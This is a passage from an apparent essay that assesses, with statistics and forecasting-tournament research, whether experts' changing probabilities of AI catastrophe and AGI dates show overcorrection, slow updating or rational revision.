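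To reject a single record at the usual 5% level, a reader would need far more movement. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, the simple argument gives a threshold of 1.8, and Augenblick and Rabin lower it to 1.64 with a stricter argument. B would have to swing between 10% and 50% eleven times to pass the lower threshold. These thresholds are cautious because they allow for the worst case. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the same two arguments give 5 and 2.69, but their numerical work suggests the real limit is nearer 1.31. Even allowing for this caution, B's 0.25 is far too little movement to reject B's record.

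A record with very little movement proves even less. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% risk of catastrophe in the next ten years, with one percentage point assigned to each year. Each year without a catastrophe removes that year's share of the risk, so the forecast falls from 10% to 9.1%, then 8.2%, and eventually to zero. The total movement is about 0.001, roughly a ninetieth of the expected 0.09. This happens 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the catastrophe occurs and the forecast jumps to 100%, which raises the average movement to 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of movement in one record is small enough to rule out a rational forecaster.

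Kwa argued that evidence about AI arrives fast enough that a well-informed forecast should often change by a percentage point in a week. By that standard, C's flat record looks odd. Lawrence, another participant, replied with a case like the ten-year one, in which a forecast of 50% risk over a decade typically changes by only about a tenth of a point a week. The two later agreed that either pattern can be rational in principle, though they thought a sufficiently smart forecaster's estimates would almost never move so little. C may also be rounding away small changes. If C spreads the risk evenly up to 2100, four uneventful years would lower a 10% estimate only to about 9.5%.

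Records on more questions would help. Augenblick and Rabin's main test averages excess movement over many updates, and they used it to find that tournament forecasters move too much. As a rule of thumb, they recommend the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. Reaching 3 would take 12 records like B's or more than 1,100 like A's, and an expert who has answered one question about catastrophe can't supply that many.

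The result still holds if the public record is incomplete because journalists happened to ask for only every third forecast, since a rational person who received the evidence in batches could have produced the shorter series. Random noise in the stated numbers does raise the excess. If C reported figures that scattered around a true belief of 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, each update would add about 0.005 on average, which is small compared with B's 0.32.

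Selective publication is a more serious problem, because an expert who gives forecasts only when alarmed leaves a record of rises, and rises from a low starting probability count as excess movement. The result still holds when experts choose when to give a forecast, as long as the record runs to the final outcome, but that isn't yet possible for forecasts about 2100.

### Revised dates for AGI

Many of the best-documented changes of view are about when AGI will arrive, and the limits on how much probabilities can move do not apply to dates. For dates, the nearest equivalent to a probability is an expected value, the average of the possible dates weighted by their probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely for some rational forecaster.

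Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is a probability, and this would be extraordinarily rare. But if the quantity can range from minus ten billion to plus ten billion, the bouncing can be almost certain. Each time the forecaster is at 0.99, the next value will nearly always be 0.01, but a minute chance of a leap to ten billion keeps the average of the possible next values at 0.99. A probability can't make such a leap because it can't exceed 100%.

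There is again a limit on expected movement once the reader knows how uncertain the forecaster is. The expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in the forecaster's variance, the usual measure of spread. Suppose that an expert expects AGI in 2045 with a standard deviation of 15 years, which is a variance of 225. A single move to 2030 is a squared change of 225, which equals the total the expert should expect on average by the time AGI arrives. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the expected total is 900, and the same move is only a quarter of it. A reader who knows only that the date went from 2045 to 2030 therefore cannot tell whether the expert moved too much.

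An expected date can also slip in the same direction for years. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 20 years. After a year without AGI, the expected wait is still 20 years, so the expected date is one year later. Each year, the 95% chance of this one-year slip is exactly balanced by the 5% chance that AGI arrives 19 years early. There is a 60% chance that the date slips ten years in a row, so someone who always says that AGI is 20 years away may be rational.

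Most forecasters give medians, partly because an expected date makes no sense if AGI might never arrive. Medians do not have the martingale property. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2050, so the median is 2050. Next year there is a 75% chance of evidence that raises the probability of 2030 to 52%, and a 25% chance of evidence that lowers it to 4%. Weighted by their chances, these average 40%, as the martingale property requires. But the median has a 75% chance of jumping to 2030 and no chance of moving to a later date. A rational expert can therefore foresee that their median will probably move 20 years earlier.

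We therefore cannot say that Kokotajlo's median moved too much when it fell by 40 years in two updates, unless we know how his forecasts were spread across dates. To apply the test, a reader needs the probability of AGI by a fixed date. In the example, the probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 40% to either 52% or 4%, and the usual limits on movement apply.

Dates can also drift because forecasters are still learning how the world works. Professional forecasts of interest rates have biased errors that an observer could partly predict from the forecasters' own revisions. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that rational forecasters can produce this pattern if they have to learn features of the process behind the data that are hard to learn. Somebody unsure of the long-run pace of AI progress could likewise revise their forecast in the same direction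 several times. This doesn't violate the martingale property, which concerns what forecasters expect in advance. An outsider looking back over the data may see a drift that the forecasters couldn't have foreseen.

### Whether the direction of updates should be predictable

Some people treat any steady trend in a forecast as a mistake. In a Facebook post, Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and contrasted this with the "random epistemic walk" of a sane person. By a similar argument, if everyone knows that a share price will probably rise, traders should have bid it up already.

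Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a rational forecaster's probability has to stay the same only on average. Suppose that a forecaster gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president in 2022. Most of the evidence so far favoured him, so the next piece probably would too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. For the average to remain 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. A rise is then more likely than a fall, and the forecast may well show a run of small rises over several months. More generally, Lewis argues that anyone who is not at 50% should expect better information to move them away from 50% more often than towards it.

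Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, accepts this and credits Lewis for discussion of it, but warns that people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as the evidence comes in. If they keep becoming more worried, Carlsmith considers that a red flag. Forecasters also shouldn't think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The 20% ceiling on B's rise to 50% is the same rule applied to a fivefold increase.

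Carlsmith allows for exceptions and gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their overall risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there is a sign to that effect one mile ahead. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. They can predict that they will probably become more worried about something unlikely to happen, but only by two percentage points. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe could similarly expect to grow somewhat more worried as AGI approaches and less worried once it proves harmless.

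The ten-year question, with its 10% risk spread evenly over the decade, supports Lewis on direction. A rational forecaster has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast ten times in a row, and dropping it straight to zero to avoid the trend would be overconfident. Carlsmith's limit also holds, because the forecast exceeds 20% only if the catastrophe happens, which has a 10% chance.

Expert A's run of rises is harder to explain. On a question with a deadline, a forecast usually falls as time passes, so A must have received enough bad news to outweigh that effect. If reassurance would have come all at once, like the sign on the river, A's forecast could have either risen slightly or fallen to zero at each step. The chances of the four rises are then 10/12, 12/15, 15/18 and 18/20, which multiply to 50%, Carlsmith's limit on the chance of a doubling. If instead each year's evidence was equally likely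 to move A's forecast up or down by the same amount, the chance of four rises in a row was one in 16.

If A had seen enough evidence for 20% at the start and moved there in instalments, the run would occur almost every time. A's record therefore favours slow updating over the two rational cases by a factor of between 2 and 16, depending on what evidence A could have expected. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters are more often overconfident and too quick to follow recent news, which would make slow updating the less common fault to begin with. He thinks that telling the difference takes a track record over several questions. A partial substitute is to ask A in advance what would lower the forecast next year, by how much and with what probability. If A expects the forecast to rise and can't name anything that would lower it, today's number is too low.

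Carlsmith noticed a similar inconsistency in his own estimates. In his 2021 report, he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were built. But when he imagined actually facing machines better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried than that. His 5% estimate soon doubled, though under his own rule he should have thought it less than 50% likely that it ever would. He thinks new evidence may have justified the increase, but that the first number may also have been wrong.

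People who were worried early sometimes cite the trend in other people's forecasts as proof of their own foresight. Lewis shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and a bolder forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine, the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of it each time. But the bold forecaster has a worse average Brier score than the crowd (0.196 compared with 0.180), because they lose more on the one miss than they gain on the nine successes.

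The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can violate the martingale property when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they can't be sure what the rational response to it is. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, which disputes this, describes one of Dorst's examples. A student who is undecided about whether guns increase safety is about to attend a liberal college, and knows that people usually leave such places with more liberal opinions. Dorst thinks the student can rationally stay at 50% while expecting to move toward the liberal view. If that is right, someone who joins an AI safety group expecting to become more worried doesn't have to raise their forecast on the first day. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe is ambiguous in this sense, so Dorst's argument could apply to many of the experts whose records a reader would want to test.

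Even without that objection, the martingale property applies only to someone whose first number was a considered probability, and many people's first estimate of AI risk was closer to a guess. Carlsmith warns them not to keep a new estimate low merely because their old one implied that such a large change was unlikely. An expert who realizes that an earlier 1% was careless and now believes 20% should say 20%, even though the record will then contain a jump that a rational forecaster starting at 1% would make at most one time in 20.

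## How updating relates to accuracy in forecasting tournaments

A series of forecasts can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. Researchers need many resolved questions to find out whether people with certain updating habits are more accurate, and much of the evidence comes from a single tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015.

### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament grew out of a National Academy of Sciences report on intelligence analysis, which called for agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. In response, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, had five university-based teams compete at forecasting world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, most of whose researchers worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

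IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season received the same payment regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards gave people a reason to be accurate. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others in teams, and gave a random share of them training in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each season, they moved the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

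A habit can predict accuracy in such a tournament only if accuracy is not mostly luck. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), tested this using the 199 questions from the first two seasons. After 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters up to that point. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' average scores stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a white paper from the project's commercial successor, also reports that superforecasters routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy.

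### People who return to a question

Mellers and colleagues then examined what distinguished the good forecasters among the 743 people who had taken part in both seasons. The strongest single predictor of accuracy was the average number of forecasts a person made per question, ahead of intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. Its correlation with error was −0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect relation in which error falls as the number of forecasts rises.

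Forecasters averaged only 1.58 forecasts per question, so much of the difference in updating is between people who returned to a question at least once and people who answered it only once. Returning can improve a score without any special judgment. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and a forecaster who returned on day 60 had about two months of news that was unavailable on the first day. When Mellers and colleagues refitted their statistical model using only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. It grew when they used only the last forecasts. Frequent updaters apparently started out no more accurate than others and gained their advantage by keeping up with events.

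This measure treats a move from 40% to 45% the same as a move from 40% to 90%. That difference in size matters when comparing expert A's small steps with expert B's jump to 50% and back.

### Size, frequency and confirmation together

Atanasov and colleagues separated the three habits, using data from all four seasons. Their main sample was 515 people who worked alone, could not see anyone else's forecasts, and had updated on at least ten questions. The 481 questions had a median length of 81 days. On average, each person attempted 113 questions and updated on 43. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each update. Confirmations made up 19% of all forecasts.

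Measuring updates and accuracy on the same questions would create a misleading link between them. If a coup happens, people who had given it a 5% chance get a very poor score and also make a very large update. The researchers therefore split each person's questions at random into two halves, used updating habits on one half to predict accuracy on the other, and swapped the halves. They repeated this with 50 different splits and reported typical results.

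The magnitude of people's updates on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.45 with their error on the other half, so people who took larger steps tended to be less accurate. The correlation was 0.49 when magnitude and error came from the same half, so surprises on particular questions explain little of the result. Across halves, the correlation with error was −0.32 for frequency and about 0.04 for confirmation.

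Forecasters' updating habits were also stable. The correlation between the two halves of the questions was 0.98 for how often a person updated and 0.79 for the magnitude of their updates, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

These figures come from people who had updated on about 21 questions in each half, whereas a public expert on AI risk may have updated on one. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way of estimating how reliable a shorter test would be, gives a rough idea of what is lost. If r is the reliability of a measure taken from one question, the reliability from k questions is

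reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 21 and a reliability of 0.79, the reliability of a single question, r, is about 0.15. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so the magnitude of updates on a single question should correlate with error on other questions at about 0.45 × √(0.15 / 0.79), or 0.2. The correlation for update frequency shrinks less, to about −0.27, because frequency is so stable. These correlations account for only about 4% and 7% of the variation in accuracy, and the calculation assumes that the questions are much alike.

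Frequent updaters tended to take smaller steps and confirm more often, so Atanasov and colleagues estimated how each of the three habits related to error with the other two held fixed. They measured error in standard deviations, relative to other people's scores on the same question. A forecaster whose update magnitude was one standard deviation above average had 0.098 more error, while the same increase in update frequency went with 0.079 less.

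An untrained forecaster with average habits would get an ordinary Brier score of about 0.36. With steps of 10 points instead of 20, the predicted score improves to 0.33, and with steps of 31 points it worsens to 0.39. Frequency makes about as much difference. The predicted score is 0.33 for someone who makes 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who makes 1.1.

Among people who updated equally often, those who confirmed more did slightly worse. Going from a confirmation rate of 1% to one of 37% worsens the predicted score from 0.35 to 0.37. This difference was hidden at first because the people who confirmed most also updated most, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also accounted for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. C's repeated 10% would therefore count slightly against C, and C's infrequent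 updating would count against C more. But the main sample left out anyone who rarely updated, so it contained nobody quite like C.

When the researchers add past accuracy to the model, the coefficient for magnitude shrinks from 0.098 to 0.024 and the one for frequency from −0.079 to −0.037, while past accuracy has by far the largest, at 0.173. (The article's text prints the magnitude figure with a minus sign, but it is positive in the table of results and in 97% of the split-half comparisons.) Someone who already has a good track record for a forecaster would learn little more from the size of that forecaster's updates. The larger coefficients from the model without past accuracy apply where no track record exists.

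To show how large the differences are, Atanasov and colleagues split forecasters at the median magnitude, 19 percentage points, and at the median frequency, 1.6 forecasts per question.

| Updates | Forecasters | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.014 | 0.224 | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.394 |
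| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.432 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.292 is what someone gets by putting 62% on the correct answer, and 0.432 corresponds to putting 54% on it. The other two measures show where the difference comes from. Calibration error is high if, for example, events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if the forecaster gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Apart from rounding,

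Brier score = 0.583 + calibration error − discrimination

where 0.583 reflects how uncertain the outcomes were and is the same for every group. Of the 0.140 gap between the best and worst groups, discrimination accounts for 0.119. This matters because a timid forecaster who never strays far from 50% also takes small steps. Such a person would discriminate badly, so timidity can't explain why the small, frequent updaters did so well.

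Making small updates was not enough for a good score. Forecasters who made small, infrequent updates did slightly worse than those who made large, frequent ones, perhaps because some of the infrequent updaters were stubborn.

By these cut-offs, A is a small, frequent updater and B is a large, frequent one, which would favour A by 0.292 to 0.374. But the cut-offs suit questions that last a few months. If A's five forecasts were a year apart, A's pace was much slower than 1.6 forecasts in 81 days.

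Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which covered three seasons of the tournament with 209 to 511 forecasters in each. On average, accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with making smaller updates and 0.52 with making more forecasts per question. These figures are higher than the earlier ones, perhaps because the researchers measured updating and accuracy in the same season and gave more credit to people who answered more questions. The data come from the same tournament as the earlier results, so this analysis is not an independent replication.

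When Karvetski and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of individual forecasts, the correlation for update size was only 0.13. Any single score depends mostly on luck, so even a good sign of skill is little help in predicting which expert will be most accurate on a particular question.

### First and last forecasts

A score averaged over the life of a question rewards people for being right early, but someone deciding today how much to believe an expert mainly needs to know whether the latest forecast is accurate. Atanasov and colleagues scored first and last forecasts separately and found that the two habits mattered at different times. The table shows how much error changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each habit.

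| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Larger updates | +0.121 | +0.044 |
| More frequent updates | +0.007 | −0.181 |
| More confirmations | +0.030 | +0.045 |

Small updates are mainly a sign that a forecaster began near the truth. Suppose two forecasters both end at 90% on an event that happens, but one started at 70% and the other at 20%. Their last forecasts have the same Brier score, 0.02. Their first forecasts score 0.18 and 1.28, and the forecaster with the worse start had to update by 70 points to reach 90%. When the researchers divided the time each question was open into thirds, update magnitude had a coefficient of 0.101 in the first third and −0.001 in the last. In the last third, people who made large updates were doing no worse than people who made small ones, other habits being equal.

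By contrast, how often forecasters updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, as Mellers and colleagues had also found, but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones.

A large change is therefore stronger evidence against the old forecast than against the new one. If an expert goes from 10% to 50%, a reader has good reason to think the 10% was poor, but much less reason to discount the 50%. People who made large changes still had slightly worse last forecasts, so there is some reason to discount the new view, but ignoring it would mostly penalize the expert for a forecast they have already abandoned.

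B's move from 50% back down to 20% is a second large change, and it mainly suggests that the 50% was a mistake. A and B both started at 10% and now say 20%, so on this question B was no further from the truth than A at the start and is no further from it now. If B's record is a reason to prefer A, it is because people who make large changes on one question tend to make them on others, where their first forecasts are often bad. That would matter a lot to someone hiring a forecaster for new questions, but less to someone who only wants to know whether to believe B's current 20%.

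Update frequency looks more useful for judging current forecasts, but part of its advantage may come from recency. A frequent updater's last forecast is likely to be recent, while an infrequent updater may not have changed theirs for two months. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because frequent updaters still did better when Atanasov and colleagues adjusted for how long a question had been open when each forecast was made. But if A, B and C all gave their latest forecasts this week, A deserves no extra credit for being up to date.

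### Superforecasters

The same habits are more pronounced among the best forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues separately analyzed 175 superforecasters, using only the forecasts they made after earning the title. These superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. Skill is only one possible reason for the difference. Superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams of 12 to 15, where a teammate's argument or news link could prompt another update.

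Comparing superforecasters with each other removes most of that problem. Those who made smaller updates were still more accurate, and the coefficient for magnitude was almost the same as in the main sample (0.100 compared with 0.098). The coefficient for frequency was about a third weaker, at −0.053, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The smaller sample accounts for some of the uncertainty. The researchers also suggest that extra updates have diminishing returns, and that people who already update very often might do worse by updating more, because they start reacting to irrelevant news.

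If so, forecasters benefit mainly from returning to a question at all, and may gain little from returning every week. An expert who revises an AI forecast 20 times a year does not clearly deserve more credit than one who revises it four times.

### Whether the habits cause the accuracy

Most of these results are correlations, and forecasters chose their own habits. Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. The extra reading may have made them more accurate and also led them to update more often. Forecasters who updated in small steps showed no sign of reading more, but they did better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In both cases, something else about the forecaster could explain both the updating pattern and the accuracy.

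The training gives somewhat better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. It took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), average estimates from different sources, and update when new information arrived. Although it gave no general advice to make small updates, trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller on average. They also updated 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy improved by roughly 8–10% in each season.

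Atanasov and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this improvement came through smaller updates. Training reduced magnitude by 0.22 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of magnitude was associated with 0.13 more error. Multiplying the two gives 0.029, which is 29% of training's total effect of 0.098. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9% to 55%. The estimated share was 17% for frequency, with an interval that includes zero, and close to zero for confirmation.

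The experiment randomized the training but not the size of updates, so the figure of 0.13 is still a correlation. Better accuracy could cause smaller updates instead of resulting from them, because someone who has learned to start with a base rate will often make a better first forecast and then have less need for a large correction. This would fit the finding that small updates mainly identify good first forecasts. The sample could also distort the estimate, since it included only people who had updated on at least ten questions, and training may affect who meets that threshold.

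The researchers warn that telling people to make smaller updates would probably not help them, and in their simulation, shrinking everyone's updates made final forecasts worse. Small updates may still be a useful sign of skill, even if they don't cause accuracy, but only while they reflect what people believe. An expert who deliberately splits one large update into five small ones would look more skilled without knowing anything more.

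### Quiet questions and sudden news

The tournament's questions may have favoured people who updated in small steps. About 73% of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with the status quo intact. A sensible forecast on such a question usually falls as the deadline approaches, so a person who logs in regularly and lowers their forecast by a few percentage points will build up a record of small, frequent updates and a good score.

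Atanasov and colleagues reran the analysis separately for these quiet questions and for all the others. The coefficient for magnitude was 0.087 on the quiet questions. On the others, which included elections and events that did happen, it was 0.028 and no longer statistically significant. The researchers noted that both coefficients had the same sign and concluded that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. That conclusion seems too strong, since the link with small steps shrank by two-thirds and might be zero. The second estimate is also less certain, because only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those questions, compared with 482 for the quiet ones. The coefficients for frequency differed less, at −0.053 and −0.045.

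The right size of an update also depends on the type of news. Much of the information available to these forecasters was subtle, such as a new economic indicator or a shift in public mood, and often called for only a small update. In a clinical drug trial, by contrast, almost all the important information arrives on a few days. If a large trial succeeds, moving from 30% to 80% may be correct, and moving from 30% to 35% is probably too little. Atanasov and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to such fields, but they think gradual political change is unlikely to explain the results, because the tournament also covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

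A study of company forecasts by Fildes and colleagues (2009) found the opposite: when experts adjusted the forecasts of statistical models, small adjustments made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them. However, the experts were adjusting a model's forecasts rather than their own, and some may have made small adjustments mainly to show that they were paying attention. An expert whose employer or audience expects regular updates could have the same motive.

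Tournament forecasters also got feedback that experts lack on the question of AI catastrophe. They saw new scores whenever a question closed, so they could learn how far to trust their first guesses. Without that feedback, small updates could just as easily come from untested confidence.

The link between updating and accuracy has also been examined in financial markets, where news is sudden and hard to anticipate. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest that ran for 12 four-week rounds from March 2022. Teams estimated the chance that each of 100 assets (50 stocks and 50 investment funds) would finish in each fifth of a ranking by return. If a team submitted nothing new, the organizers carried its previous forecasts forward. Of the 163 teams that competed from the start, only 26 made a new submission in every round, and these included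 all five winners of the forecasting prize. Yet the overall correlation between the number of submissions and performance was weak.

Both results make sense if updating helps only people who can learn something from the news. Only 38 of the 163 M6 teams beat a benchmark that gave every asset an equal chance of finishing in each fifth. A team that entered those equal chances in the first round and never submitted again would have done at least as well as 77% of the field. The comparison with the Good Judgment Project is loose, because each M6 round covered a new four-week period, so a new submission did not revise an earlier answer to the same question.

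Makridakis and colleagues had also expected teams that kept a consistent investment strategy to do better than teams that changed course. They found a correlation of only −0.1 between the number of large changes a team made, such as a switch from a few assets to many, and its risk-adjusted returns. The team that won the investment prize changed its strategy eight times.

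## Telling overcorrection from a justified large change

Overcorrection means changing a forecast by more than the new evidence warrants. People who make large updates tend to be less accurate, but sometimes the evidence does warrant a large change. To judge whether a particular update was an overcorrection, a reader needs some idea of how much change the evidence warranted.

Trying hard not to be stubborn can lead people to overcorrect. Atanasov and colleagues cite research on American intelligence training. The training stresses the danger of reacting too little to new evidence, so it may lead analysts to react too much.

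### How much evidence a change needs

Bayes' rule gives the warranted change in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The new odds are 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. Justifying a jump to 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25.

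Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a large change. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which justifies raising a probability from 1% to 21%. If all three instead come from tests of the same new AI model, they largely repeat each other, and the justified probability may be much nearer to 2.9%, the result of updating on only one of them.

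Now suppose that a new model does far better on a difficult benchmark than the expert expected. Surprise alone justifies nothing. If the expert thought the result had a 5% chance whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay where it is. A lack of surprise, however, limits how far the forecast can move. P(evidence | catastrophe) cannot exceed 1, so

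P(catastrophe | evidence) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(evidence)

Expert B's estimate had at most a 20% chance of rising from 10% to 50%, so B must also have given any single result that could justify the rise at most a 20% chance beforehand. If B had given the result a 40% chance, it could by itself justify a rise from 10% to at most 25%. A novice can check this without understanding the result.

Benchmarks also mostly measure what AI can do, which is only part of the risk. B's original 10% might have come from an 80% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people before the deadline, and a 12.5% chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Even if the benchmark result made B certain that someone would build it, the overall risk would rise only to 12.5%. To reach 50%, B would also have to think such AI much more dangerous than before, perhaps because it would arrive before anyone knew how to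 control it. B should be able to defend that claim separately.

### Weak signals and strong signals

People are often bad at judging how strong a piece of evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied this by giving 500 people a card problem with a known answer. A computer picked one of two decks at random. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. Each participant saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that the computer had picked each deck. If 95% of one deck and 5% of the other are diamonds, a diamond is strong evidence, and the correct probability for the deck with more diamonds is 95%. If the shares are 52.5% and 47.5%, it is only 52.5%.

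Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found that people react too little. But in the 21 papers covered by a major survey, nobody had tested a single card from decks less lopsided than 60–40. Augenblick and colleagues included much weaker evidence and got the opposite result for it. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but on average participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The switch came with decks in which about 64% of the cards were of one suit. The fitted curve is

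perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. According to this curve, the average participant acts as if a 52.5% deck were a 54% deck, and as if a 95% deck were an 88% deck.

The researchers think this happens because people usually know which way to move but only roughly how far, so they move by close to a moderate amount, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The pattern was stronger among people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning and those with less practice at the task.

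Card problems are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each of a series of shots, and compared their answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. The fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and shots in the last quarter less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. Financial markets showed a similar pattern. The probabilities implied by options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, moved too much when the outcome was months away, and by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

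News about AI includes many weak signals, such as model releases, benchmark scores and alarming interviews, and only a few strong ones. Suppose an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% reads 20 mildly alarming reports over a year, each 1.05 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming. If the reports are independent, they justify raising the estimate to about 23%. An expert who misjudges each report as the card players did will reach about 40%. The same expert will underreact to strong evidence. A finding 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming should raise an estimate of 1% to 17%, but an expert following the same curve will reach only 7%.

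These figures are only a rough guide. A follow-up experiment found the same pattern with starting probabilities of 25% and 33%, but no participant started as low as 1%. Participants also reacted less to several cards shown together than to one card of the same total strength, so an expert who reads the 20 reports in one sitting may not go as far as 40%. The theory also assumes that people can easily tell which way the evidence points, and with AI they often can't. When testers catch a model deceiving them, one expert may worry because the model was deceptive, while another is reassured because the testers caught it.

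Other research gives some reason to think that overreaction is the more likely error in forecasts of catastrophe. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people given the same information underreacted when working out a hidden fact about the present but overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex situations with noisy signals, which fairly describes AI risk.

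### Too much movement but not enough distance

Data from the Good Judgment Project's tournament show signs of both errors. Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 forecasters on 291 events between 2011 and 2014, adding the actual outcome to the end of each forecast stream. Movement should equal uncertainty reduction on average, but it was 20% higher than that. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved only about 5% too much.

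Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain all of the excess. To produce this much through carelessness alone, forecasters who believed 50% would have had to report numbers that varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 13 points, which the researchers consider implausible.

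Atanasov and colleagues tested whether these forecasters should have made smaller updates. They recalculated each person's forecasts as if every update had been up to 30% larger or smaller, then scored the last forecast on each question. In this simulation, 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. The remaining 10% would not have gained from either.

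Making everyone's updates 20–30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that choosing forecasters who make small updates would help about 100 times as much. The gain may be small partly because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a larger update takes a forecast from 10% to 5%, the score improves by only 0.015 if the event does not happen but worsens by 0.185 if it does.

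Both results can hold because the simulation scored only the last forecast, which depends on the total distance from the first one, while movement includes every step along the way. Suppose the evidence warrants a fall from 50% to 10%. A forecaster says 50%, 70%, 40%, 60% and then 20%, and the event does not happen. Including the final drop to zero, movement is 0.37, well above the uncertainty reduction of 0.25, yet the last forecast is still too high. Making every update 30% larger would have brought it down to 11%.

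Atanasov and colleagues found both patterns in their sample. Excess movement averaged 0.074 per question for the half of forecasters who made the largest updates, and only 0.006 for the other half. The second group's forecasts had about the right amount of movement, but their updates still tended to be slightly too small, and they would have gained 0.7% on average from larger ones.

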